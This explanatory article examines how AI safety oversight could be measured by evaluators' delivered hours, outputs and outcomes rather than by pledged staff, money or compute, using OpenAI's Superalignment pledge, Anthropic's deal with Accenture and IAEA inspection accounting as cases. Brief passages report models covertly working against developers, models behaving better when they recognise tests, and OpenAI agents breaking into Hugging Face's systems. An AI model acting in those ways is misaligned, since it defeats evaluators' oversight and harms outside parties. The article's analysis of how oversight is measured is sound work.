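# Measuring AI safety oversight by the work delivered rather than the staff, money or compute pledged

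## What does it mean to measure oversight by the work done?

Oversight of an AI developer means checking its models and safety practices by testing, review, monitoring or audit, with some power to inform or change its decisions. Most of the effort goes into frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tend to announce oversight by stating how many people, how much money or what share of computing power will go into it. Such an announcement is a pledge, a public promise of resources or access made before the work is done. It does not establish how long anyone will spend examining a model or what they will find, and there is much less public information about either.

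Measuring oversight by the work done means counting after staff, money or compute have been put to use, rather than when they are pledged. What to count is less obvious. Hours, finished tests and repaired flaws are all candidates, and they can lead to different assessments of the same piece of work.

### Who does the checking

A developer's own safety staff evaluate the model in-house and can see things that no outsider can. The company usually publishes some of their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. But these staff work for the company whose launch they might delay, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on them to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early.

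Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or review safety claims. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen worldwide. SecureBio tests what models know about biology. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. It takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. Since then, a few groups have begun to place embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access meant to resemble an employee's.

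Governments have institutes of their own, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release. A state body can also draw on national security expertise that private groups lack, a point in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to carry most of the load, and would rather have private auditors under public supervision. (Several of them work for organisations that might do that auditing.)

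An audit is a third party's verification of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Many outside tests are narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. An auditor in Brundage and colleagues' sense would also examine the company's security, its governance and how it decides that a model is safe enough. They wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist for frontier AI, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of its lowest level. METR can therefore be an evaluator on one project and something close to an auditor on the next, so "auditor" is better understood as a role than as a type of firm.

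### What fills the working week

Much of the work happens before testers get access to the model. The AI Security Institute said it designed its tests and drafted its report in advance, and had both approved, so that staff could start as soon as access began. Its designers first work out how a capability might lead to harm, then write relevant tasks. They also need baseline scores from people or earlier models, because a score on a new test is hard to interpret on its own.

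Then the team runs the tests. Some are sets of questions that software can put to a model and grade, using marking schemes that experts wrote. Others give the model tools and a longer task, for instance finding a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A model that fails may have had poor instructions, so evaluators spend time on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, adding tools or training the model further to find out what it can do at its best. Experts also probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. This examines the model in more depth than automated testing but covers less, and the institute usually tried each scenario only once. Human studies are the slowest tests. They compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

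The institute sorted this work into tiers. A light, automated round took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with manual work took one to two weeks, and the deepest rounds could take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier was supposed to trigger the next. The institute called the scheme an ideal it had not yet reached, but the tiers give a rough idea of what work can be done in different amounts of time.

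Reviewers of a company's safety practices spend more of their week reading. For one review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The evidence for another, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included answers to more than two dozen questions and passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week plan in which the nonprofit's staff will go through many transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a run. They will also go through OpenAI's internal tests and its safety-case documents (the written argument that a model is safe enough to use).

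Evaluators also need to interview employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator can request only the documents she knows or suspects exist, but an engineer can mention others in an interview.

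Last comes the writing, and with it the company's requests for redactions.

### From pledge to outcome

A promise of oversight takes effect in five stages: the pledge, the resources a company allocates to it, the time evaluators spend on the task, the outputs of their work, and the outcomes. Much can be lost between these stages. Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces that ten outside specialists will each spend twenty working days with its next model before release. The pledge is for 200 person-days, where a person-day is one person working for one day.

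Allocated resources are the named staff, signed contract, budget and system accounts that the company and the evaluator actually commit. Larkfield's security office has to approve each specialist, and by the start date it has cleared only six, so the 200 person-days have become 120. The access granted can also fall short of what was promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Transluce says the terms it later agreed with OpenAI are not comparable to that.

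The six also need an access window, the calendar period when they can use the model or the company's systems. Larkfield's model comes out of training a week late, but the company keeps its release date, so the window shrinks from twenty working days to fifteen and the available work falls from 120 person-days to 90. Similarly, NPR reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model after the two had agreed on five. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

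Time on task is working time spent on the assessment itself, excluding negotiation, waiting and any time without usable access. At Larkfield, the accounts don't work for the first two days. Later the company replaces the model with a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), and the evaluators' software fails for three days. That leaves ten usable days for six people, or 60 person-days, which is 30% of the pledge. This shortfall can happen without anyone at Larkfield acting in bad faith.

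Published dates rarely show how much time people spent on the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says its assessment of four developers ran from 16 February to 16 March. For a later study of Anthropic, the company supplied METR with internal data over about eleven weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Eleven weeks could mean two people working part-time or a team of ten, so a count of the work also requires the number of people and the days each of them spent.

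An output measure counts what the work produced, such as tests completed, claims checked or flaws found. Larkfield's evaluators planned twelve sets of tests but finish seven, and they drop the staff interviews. They find three flaws, but the public report shows only two because Larkfield has one redacted as commercially sensitive. The public output of an assessment can therefore be much smaller than its full output. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

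An outcome measure counts what changed because of the work, such as a flaw fixed, a release delayed or an incident prevented. Larkfield repairs one flaw before release, promises to repair another, disputes the third, and launches on the day it had planned. So 200 promised person-days have led to one repair. The public presumably cares most about outcomes, but they are also the hardest to establish. Larkfield's own staff might have caught the same flaw a week later, and there is nothing to count when an incident never happens. Brundage and colleagues cite real cases in which the British and American institutes found safety issues in testing and developers dealt with them before release.

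Oversight can also grow beyond what was first pledged. SecureBio began with the narrowest of three levels of access at Anthropic, which said it would consider widening that access after the first review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A measure that counts only shortfalls would miss any such increase.

### Why the choice of measure matters

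Suppose all ten specialists had turned up at Larkfield and then waited twenty days for working accounts. The company could truthfully report that it had kept its headcount pledge, even though time on task would be zero. A pledge of computing power can mislead in the opposite direction. A developer might promise a tenth of its computers to safety research, break the pledge by delivering only a third of that, and still get excellent oversight from a small team that reads transcripts and talks to engineers, because that work takes little computing power. The best-known pledge of this kind is OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Even a complete account of those machines would not show what the safety researchers learned with them.

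Time on task is a closer measure of the work than the resources pledged, and it excludes time spent waiting, which can't be seen in a headcount. There is also some reason to expect that more time leads to more confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and expect the higher levels to take longer because the auditors take less on trust and verify more claims directly.

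Sixty person-days with a customer's access are not the same as sixty with internal documents and staff to question, though. The timing of the work also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants embedded access for itself. If the paper is right, an extra hundred person-days just before release would have made no difference to that incident.

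Outputs may be a better measure than time, but they have limits too. A skilled team with its tests ready may do in two days what another does in ten, yet the slower team would score higher on a count of hours. But evaluators can raise a count of completed tests by choosing easy ones. If they report no flaws, the model may be safe, or they may not have searched hard enough. Even a well-made test may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Seven completed sets of tests may therefore be worth less than they appear, and neither the hours spent nor the number of tests completed would show this.

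Either measure is of little use to the public unless outsiders can check it, and at the end of 2025 they mostly couldn't. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and that system cards often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. Some evaluators now publish their working conditions. The public knows about SecureBio's missing day because SecureBio disclosed it, and Transluce intends to report which of its access requests OpenAI declined. These disclosures come from the evaluators themselves, who may have to accept an attestation, a formal statement by the company that a fact is true, for evidence they cannot inspect. Evaluators also depend on developers for future access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of the access they had.

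## What became of pledges made in compute, money and staff?

Compute pledges are the best documented, because people with inside knowledge of one talked to a reporter when it went wrong. Compute means the use of specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), to train and run AI models. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

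### The Superalignment pledge

The team's plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. Along the way, the team would use AI models to help people judge the work of other models, automate the search for bad behaviour, and train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

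Little of this was oversight of the models OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI had delivered every promised chip, they would have gone into research on future methods, and the hours spent examining the next release could have stayed the same.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported for Fortune that the promised compute had never arrived. Half a dozen sources who knew the team's work told him that its budget came out of OpenAI's regular compute allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter, and never came close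 to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPUs between quarterly reviews. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals.

These sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI equity, so readers can't check how each knew the numbers. But Leike wrote under his own name, after resigning, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and the board fired Sam Altman and Altman then returned, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. None thought the team had received the promised 20%, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

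In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. The age of the chips matters because a share of the chips isn't the same as a share of the computation. If a team has 2 of a company's 100 chips, and those two run at a third of the speed of the others, it has about 0.7% of the company's capacity.

Neither article includes a figure from OpenAI for what it delivered. The company's public answers were about the direction of its safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers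 into its wider research arm rather than keep them isolated. Despite his headline, he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

### What 20% could have meant

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% is calculated, which one of Kahn's sources said the company had never set out. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

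The table below works these out with invented numbers. In it, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then doubles every year. The last row shows a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI held each year, which it did not promise. People can easily misread the pledge that way, because shortened versions such as Tech Brew's "a fifth of its computing power" leave out the date.

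| How the 20% applies | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of one year's 2023 compute, mostly delivered in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% of the compute held in each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The totals range from 20 to 300 units. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of capacity as the company grows. Twenty units are 20% of capacity in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, when capacity has reached 800 units.

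If the New Yorker's 1–2% means 1 or 2 units in the first year (Tech Brew does not give the base), that is at most a tenth of what 20% a year required, and 20–40% of what 5% a year required. It would still be on schedule if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in year four. In that case, nobody could show a breach until the four years end in July 2027, after the team had already closed.

It is hard to believe that Leike had such a schedule in mind when he called the 20% no small amount. But OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem, not to the team. It described Superalignment as its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could in principle count their compute too. The word "secured" is also vague, since it might include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The reporting is therefore good evidence that the team received far less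 than most people took the pledge to mean, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge's terms, which were imprecise.

### A billion dollars each

The sum that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced in September 2026 is arguably not a pledge at all. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards, under the lead of its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each "expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity in this area" over five years. To expect something is not to promise it. Accenture made this explicit at the foot of its own press release, where it lists "expects" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement and adds that such statements are not "promises that goals or targets will be met". (Companies with shares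 on an American exchange add this sort of disclaimer as a matter of routine, so it isn't a sign of bad faith.)

The two documents also describe the purpose of the money differently. Anthropic's "this area" is the independent evaluation of frontier AI. In Accenture's release, the same billion is for "AI safety" and, under the headline, for "building AI safely", which could cover almost anything a careful AI company does. The difference matters because the two firms have other business together. In an earlier commercial deal, Anthropic said they would co-invest in a centre of excellence for Claude, its AI model, and described Accenture's innovation hubs for clients as places for "safe AI co-creation". A purpose as broad as AI safety would let either company count that spending towards its billion, though neither has to.

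It is also unclear whether the two billions are separate. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If Anthropic pays Accenture $300 million and Accenture spends it all on evaluators' salaries, each company could report investing $300 million. The announced total would be $600 million, but the evaluators would have received $300 million.

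Accenture's release contains no yearly schedule, no list of what counts as investment and no number of evaluators or working days. If the spending were spread evenly, each company would invest $200 million a year, which is roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. How much evaluator time that would buy depends on what else the money pays for. If a full-time evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and works 220 days, spending all $200 million on evaluators would pay for 400 people and 88,000 person-days. If nine-tenths went on software, computing and training courses, the remainder would pay for 40 people and 8,800 person-days. The companies could describe either outcome as $200 million invested in capacity.

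Even 8,800 person-days a year would be a lot in a field where SecureBio got four business days with a new OpenAI model. But that figure would count days of employment rather than time spent on the work. Anthropic acknowledges that many details of embedded evaluation are unsettled, so it might not have been able to specify a number of days even if it had wanted to.

More money from the developer can also weaken the evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, The Straits Times reported. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition. METR was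 in talks to take part with its own funding, so the days its evaluators worked would not be counted in Anthropic's billion. Spending is therefore a poor guide to how much checking is done.

### Who counts as safety staff

A journalist's sources put the Superalignment team at about 25 people, but this does not mean that OpenAI had hired 25 more people to work on safety. Leike said at the time that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the new one, AIwire reported. OpenAI was open about this and also advertised for new researchers, but counting everyone on the new team as additional safety staff would have credited the company with people it already had. Counting the team's members could have led to the opposite mistake in May 2024, when the number would have dropped to zero even if some of them continued the same research elsewhere in the company.

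In August 2026 Anthropic said that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. A transfer is better evidence than a new team name because the people have changed what they do. But probably only some of that work is oversight. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft is safety work by most definitions, while keeping the service from crashing is safety work only in a loose sense, and neither job requires testing what a model can do. A count of transfers also doesn't measure how long people stay in their new jobs. Altman used an even broader category when he told the New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would go on running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

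Relabelling and part-time roles can inflate a headcount without anyone lying. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has 20 people who test models full time. It moves its 30 privacy engineers into a department with "AI safety" in the name and asks 50 product engineers to spend one day a week on safety reviews. Larkfield can now announce that its safety staff have grown from 20 to 100. But the privacy engineers do the same work as before, and the 50 part-timers add up to ten full-time jobs. The headcount has grown fivefold, but the work has grown only by half, from 20 full-time equivalents to 30, or from 4,400 person-days a year to 6,600. Even 6,600 is probably too high, since product engineers may skip safety reviews when they have a launch coming up.

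### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Promises without numbers are even harder to check. In 2023 and 2024 the White House persuaded 16 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, which included outside red-teaming, protection of model weights and the "empowering" of trust and safety teams. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which companies had kept them. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and all four researchers settled the rest together.

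The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this average, but the companies' individual scores add up to the lower figure.)

The indicator closest to a resource pledge measured whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it gave the team adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had made their teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process and had authorised the teams to block malicious users. This evidence concerned the teams' authority more than their staff numbers. OpenAI failed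 this indicator, although it had the top overall score and had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute to safety research.

A company with a low score may have done the work it pledged and published nothing, and it could have good reason not to publish how it secures model weights. A company can also score well without doing much oversight. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, so Kahn's account of the refused GPUs could not have lowered OpenAI's score. They gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company also did something that undercut it. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio reached 92%, partly because companies whose models don't generate either passed automatically. On a yes-or-no indicator for outside red-teaming, two days of testing can earn the same point as two months.

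The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed next averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have scored well by carrying on as before, like Larkfield with its renamed department. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did for each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. Their scores do not cover the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

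### The case for promising resources

Still, a promise of resources has advantages over a promise to take safety seriously, and the Superalignment case illustrates most of them. The company already kept a compute budget, so Kahn's sources could say that the team had got nowhere near 20% without judging whether its research was any good. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had to devise their own test of what counted as an empowered team before they could score anyone. Payrolls, invoices and logs of which team used which chips exist for ordinary business reasons, and an outsider allowed to read them could compare them with a pledge.

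Resources also limit what a team can do. Superalignment published a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A shortfall in resources is therefore more informative than full delivery, because any work that needed the missing chips did not happen, whereas delivering the chips doesn't guarantee that the work was done.

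A team also can't easily plan a four-year research programme around a budget that managers reopen every quarter. With a guaranteed share of compute, Superalignment could have decided in 2023 what to build in 2025 and whom to hire for it. According to Kahn's sources, its compute depended instead on Sutskever's standing inside the company, and after he left nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for it.

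The main objection is that nobody knows four years ahead which mix of chips, people and access will be most useful. Altman and Brockman's preference for rigorous testing may have been a sincere judgement about what would work best. If OpenAI had moved GPUs from Superalignment to the people who test models before release, it would have fallen further behind on its pledge but might have improved its oversight. A measure based only on the promised 20% would have counted that move purely as a loss. Kahn's reporting contains no evidence that OpenAI made such a move.

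Better drafting can't ensure that a fixed share is the right share, but it would fix most of the problems with the arithmetic. OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) that its 2023 chips could supply in each quarter until July 2027, and published the amount delivered after every quarter. Outsiders would then have known by October 2023 whether the company was keeping its word. Anthropic and Accenture could publish what they spend each year on evaluators' pay, count any payment between them only once, and give the number of person-days that money bought.

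## How can time spent on oversight be counted?

A company that publishes a number of person-days also has to explain what it counted as a person-day. It could count every day an evaluator had a working account, or only the hours she spent on the assessment. The two rules can give very different totals for the same work, and an outsider who sees only the total can't tell which rule the company used.

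### Four quantities that people confuse

The length of the access window is the easiest figure to publish because it requires only a start date and an end date. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes windows that range from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. But the length of a window doesn't depend on how many evaluators use it.

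Days of usable access are the days within the window on which evaluators can do their planned work. A model that answers questions but cuts off long tasks may be fine for a team running a question-and-answer test but useless for a team testing hacking. It makes sense for the evaluator to judge which days qualify, because the company's server records might look normal on a day when her account had the wrong permissions.

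Person-days present are the days each evaluator was at work on the project, added up over the team. They include days of waiting, so they are close to what an invoice would show. Time on task leaves out the waiting, and it also leaves out the parts of a good day that go on other things, such as security training or a call with the company's lawyers. A simple formula gives the hours:

delivered hours = people × days of usable access × hours per day × share of time on the assessment

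A team of six with a window of 20 eight-hour working days could deliver at most 6 × 20 × 8 = 960 hours. If access works on only 15 of those days, and the team spends 60% of its time on those days on the assessment, it delivers 6 × 15 × 8 × 0.6 = 432 hours, or 45% of the maximum. A team of two that has usable access on all 40 days of a longer window and spends 90% of its time on the assessment delivers 2 × 40 × 8 × 0.9 = 576 hours.

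| | Team of six | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Access window | 20 working days | 40 working days |
| Days of usable access | 15 | 40 |
| Person-days present | 120 | 80 |
| Time on task | 432 hours | 576 hours |

The team of six has three times the staff of the team of two and 50% more person-days present, but the team of two delivers a third more hours. A company that wanted to look generous could accurately publish the headcount for the larger team and the window for the smaller one.

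The formula multiplies its terms, so small losses compound. If the usable days, the length of the working day and the share of time spent on the assessment each fall by 10%, the hours fall by 27%.

The formula also assumes that everyone on the team had the same access. If they didn't, the evaluator has to work out each person's hours and add them up. Suppose two of the six had 15 usable days, but the other four had only five because their security clearance came late. The team then had 50 person-days of usable access instead of 90, and at the same 60% it delivered 240 hours.

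The last term is the hardest to establish. A staff list and an access log can supply the first two, but only the evaluators know how they spent their time, and they may fill in their timesheets from memory at the end of the week. Without reliable timesheets, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. With a share between 50% and 80%, the team of six delivered between 360 and 576 hours, and at the top of that range it would have matched the pair.

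The formula leaves out some of the work. Evaluators prepare tests before access begins and often keep reading transcripts after it ends. These hours should be reported separately, because adding them to the total would make it a better measure of the evaluators' effort but a worse measure of the access the company gave. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may also assign its own employees to oversee a longer evaluation. Oversight takes up this staff time, but support tasks such as resetting passwords aren't assessment. The time software spends running tests also needs a separate count, because a test can run overnight and use a lot of computing without anyone working on it.

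### How nuclear inspectors count their days

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 1972 model for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, defines a unit of inspection time and limits how much inspection time the agency may use.

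The IAEA counts inspection time in man-days, which it now calls person-days of inspection. Paragraph 109 defines a man-day as "a day during which a single inspector has access to a facility", for no more than eight hours in total. A man-year is 300 man-days. There is no minimum length, and under the IAEA's safeguards glossary an inspection that takes only a small part of a day still counts as one person-day. The unit therefore measures access, and an inspector who spends 40 minutes checking a seal uses one person-day, the same as an inspector who measures plutonium all day.

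Paragraph 80 sets the limits, and they depend on how much nuclear material a facility holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. The IAEA measures this in effective kilograms, written E, which give more weight to material that is closer to weapons grade. For plants that work with plutonium, or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days. The agreement also puts a floor under this maximum of 1.5 person-years, which is 450 person-days. Reactors and sealed stores have a flat limit of a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days. For everything else the limit is 100 + 0.4 × E. (All of this applies above five effective kilograms. Smaller facilities get at most one routine inspection a year.)

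A plant that holds 400 kilograms of plutonium and handles less than that in a year has an E of 400, because an effective kilogram of plutonium is a kilogram. Its limit is 30 × √400 = 600 person-days, or two person-years. At eight hours a day, that is at most 4,800 hours of access. For a plant with 100 kilograms, the formula gives 300 person-days, so the floor applies and the limit is 450. The floor makes no difference at 225 kilograms or more. It applies only to the maximum, so the smaller plant may still get fewer than 450 person-days of inspection.

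These limits exist partly to protect the countries under inspection. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum that still makes safeguards effective, and paragraph 82 provides for consultation if a country thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular facilities. Because the limits are maximums, rounding a short visit up to a whole day favours the country by using up more of the agency's allowance. In AI oversight, the worry is instead that evaluators will get too little time, so the same rounding would favour the developer. A company that let an evaluator in for one hour on each of 20 days could report 20 person-days when it had given her two and a half days of access. AI developers could define the unit in writing, as the IAEA does, but they would need to count hours.

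The IAEA's planning figures are also worth copying. Its glossary distinguishes the legal maximum of routine inspection at a facility from an estimate of how much the facility will need if it runs as designed. A second estimate, usually smaller, allows for expected events such as a long shutdown. An AI developer could publish the hours it promised, the hours it expected once the model was delayed, and the hours evaluators actually worked. Readers could then see whether a shortfall came from the original plan or from a late change.

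### Why the agency also counts calendar days

The IAEA's best-known figure for inspection effort is calendar days in the field, rather than person-days. In its safeguards statement for 2023, the IAEA (2024) defines these as days spent on inspections and several other kinds of verification visit, including the associated travel and rest. It doesn't explain why it uses both units, but the definitions suggest a reason. The agency compares person-days with the legal maximum for each facility, so they have to exclude travel. Calendar days are closer to the staff time a trip takes. An inspector might fly out on Monday, spend two hours at a plant on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday, fly home on Thursday and rest on Friday. That trip takes five calendar days and counts as two person-days of inspection, with ten hours of access.

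Even people who know the definitions can use them loosely. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the head of the agency's safeguards department as saying that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days "at nuclear facilities" and other locations in 2023. If this is the total in the agency's statement, it includes days spent on travel and rest.

The IAEA counted time more carefully during the pandemic. It reported more than 14,600 days in the field for 2021 and listed another 2,135 days of quarantine separately, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. Including the quarantine days would have raised the total by about 15% without any more inspection. An AI evaluator who spends a week waiting for a working account is much like an inspector in quarantine, so an honest count would list that week separately too.

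Staff numbers are a poor substitute for either unit. The IAEA's *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* reports that about 280 inspectors shared the field days of 2021, which comes to roughly 52 days each. An earlier IAEA article, with figures for 2015, gave an average of around 100 travel days a year per inspector. The pandemic may explain some of this gap, and the two articles may not count the same people or trips. Multiplying the 2021 headcount by the older average would give 28,000 field days, nearly twice the real number.

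The length of a visit can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many inspectors took part. Checking the full inventory of a large facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to the IAEA. A two-week visit could therefore involve 140 person-days of work.

### Budgeting by procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, budgets inspection hours by procedure. Its index gives each type of inspection its own numbered document. Separate procedures cover a plant's emergency operating instructions, its simulators, routine visits to suppliers and visits made in response to a problem. The index also dates each version, so anyone comparing two years can check whether the procedure changed.

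A budget for each procedure can reveal gaps that a total would hide. Larkfield might agree with its evaluators on 200 hours of hacking tests, 120 hours of staff interviews and 80 hours of reading transcripts. If the hacking tests then take 300 hours, the transcripts take 100 and the interviews never happen, the total is still the planned 400 hours, and only the separate budgets show that the interviews were missed.

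However, evaluators may start fitting their work to the budgeted hours. If a procedure allows 80 hours for reviewing transcripts and something odd turns up in the 79th, the evaluators need to be free to continue, and the company shouldn't be able to treat the 80 hours as a limit. The budget works better as a forecast, with a sentence explaining any large difference from the actual hours.

### Red-teaming hours in system cards

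Some system cards, including OpenAI's for GPT-5, report the hours spent on red-teaming. That total is more informative than the number of testers, but it can still leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

Suppose Larkfield's card reports 6,000 hours of red-teaming by 300 outside testers, an average of 20 hours each. All 300 might have worked 20 hours, or 280 might have worked ten hours each and 20 specialists 160 hours each. In the second case, the specialists had time to learn how the model fails and build an attack over several weeks, which hardly anyone could do in ten hours.

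Larkfield's figure also depends on what it counted as an hour. If it added up the sessions it paid for, and testers spent a quarter of each session on instructions and forms, they spent 4,500 hours testing. If two-thirds of that time went on an early checkpoint, they spent only 1,500 hours on the version the public received. The other 3,000 hours were still useful, because problems are often easier to fix early, but they provide weaker evidence about the finished product, especially if Larkfield changed its safeguards in between.

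The kind of access evaluators have also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view of them and lets evaluators train the model further. An hour of black-box testing adds as much to a total as an hour of white-box testing, though the two allow quite different tests. A card could report the hours at each level.

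A system card could also separate the hours by who did the work. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority does this for its national inspections, which are separate from the IAEA's. *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* lists 1,954 person-days of inspection, 144 by the authority's own safeguards inspectors and 1,810 by inspectors from the Nuclear Material Control Center. A system card would list separate hours for the developer's employees, contractors the developer hired, and evaluators who took no money from it.

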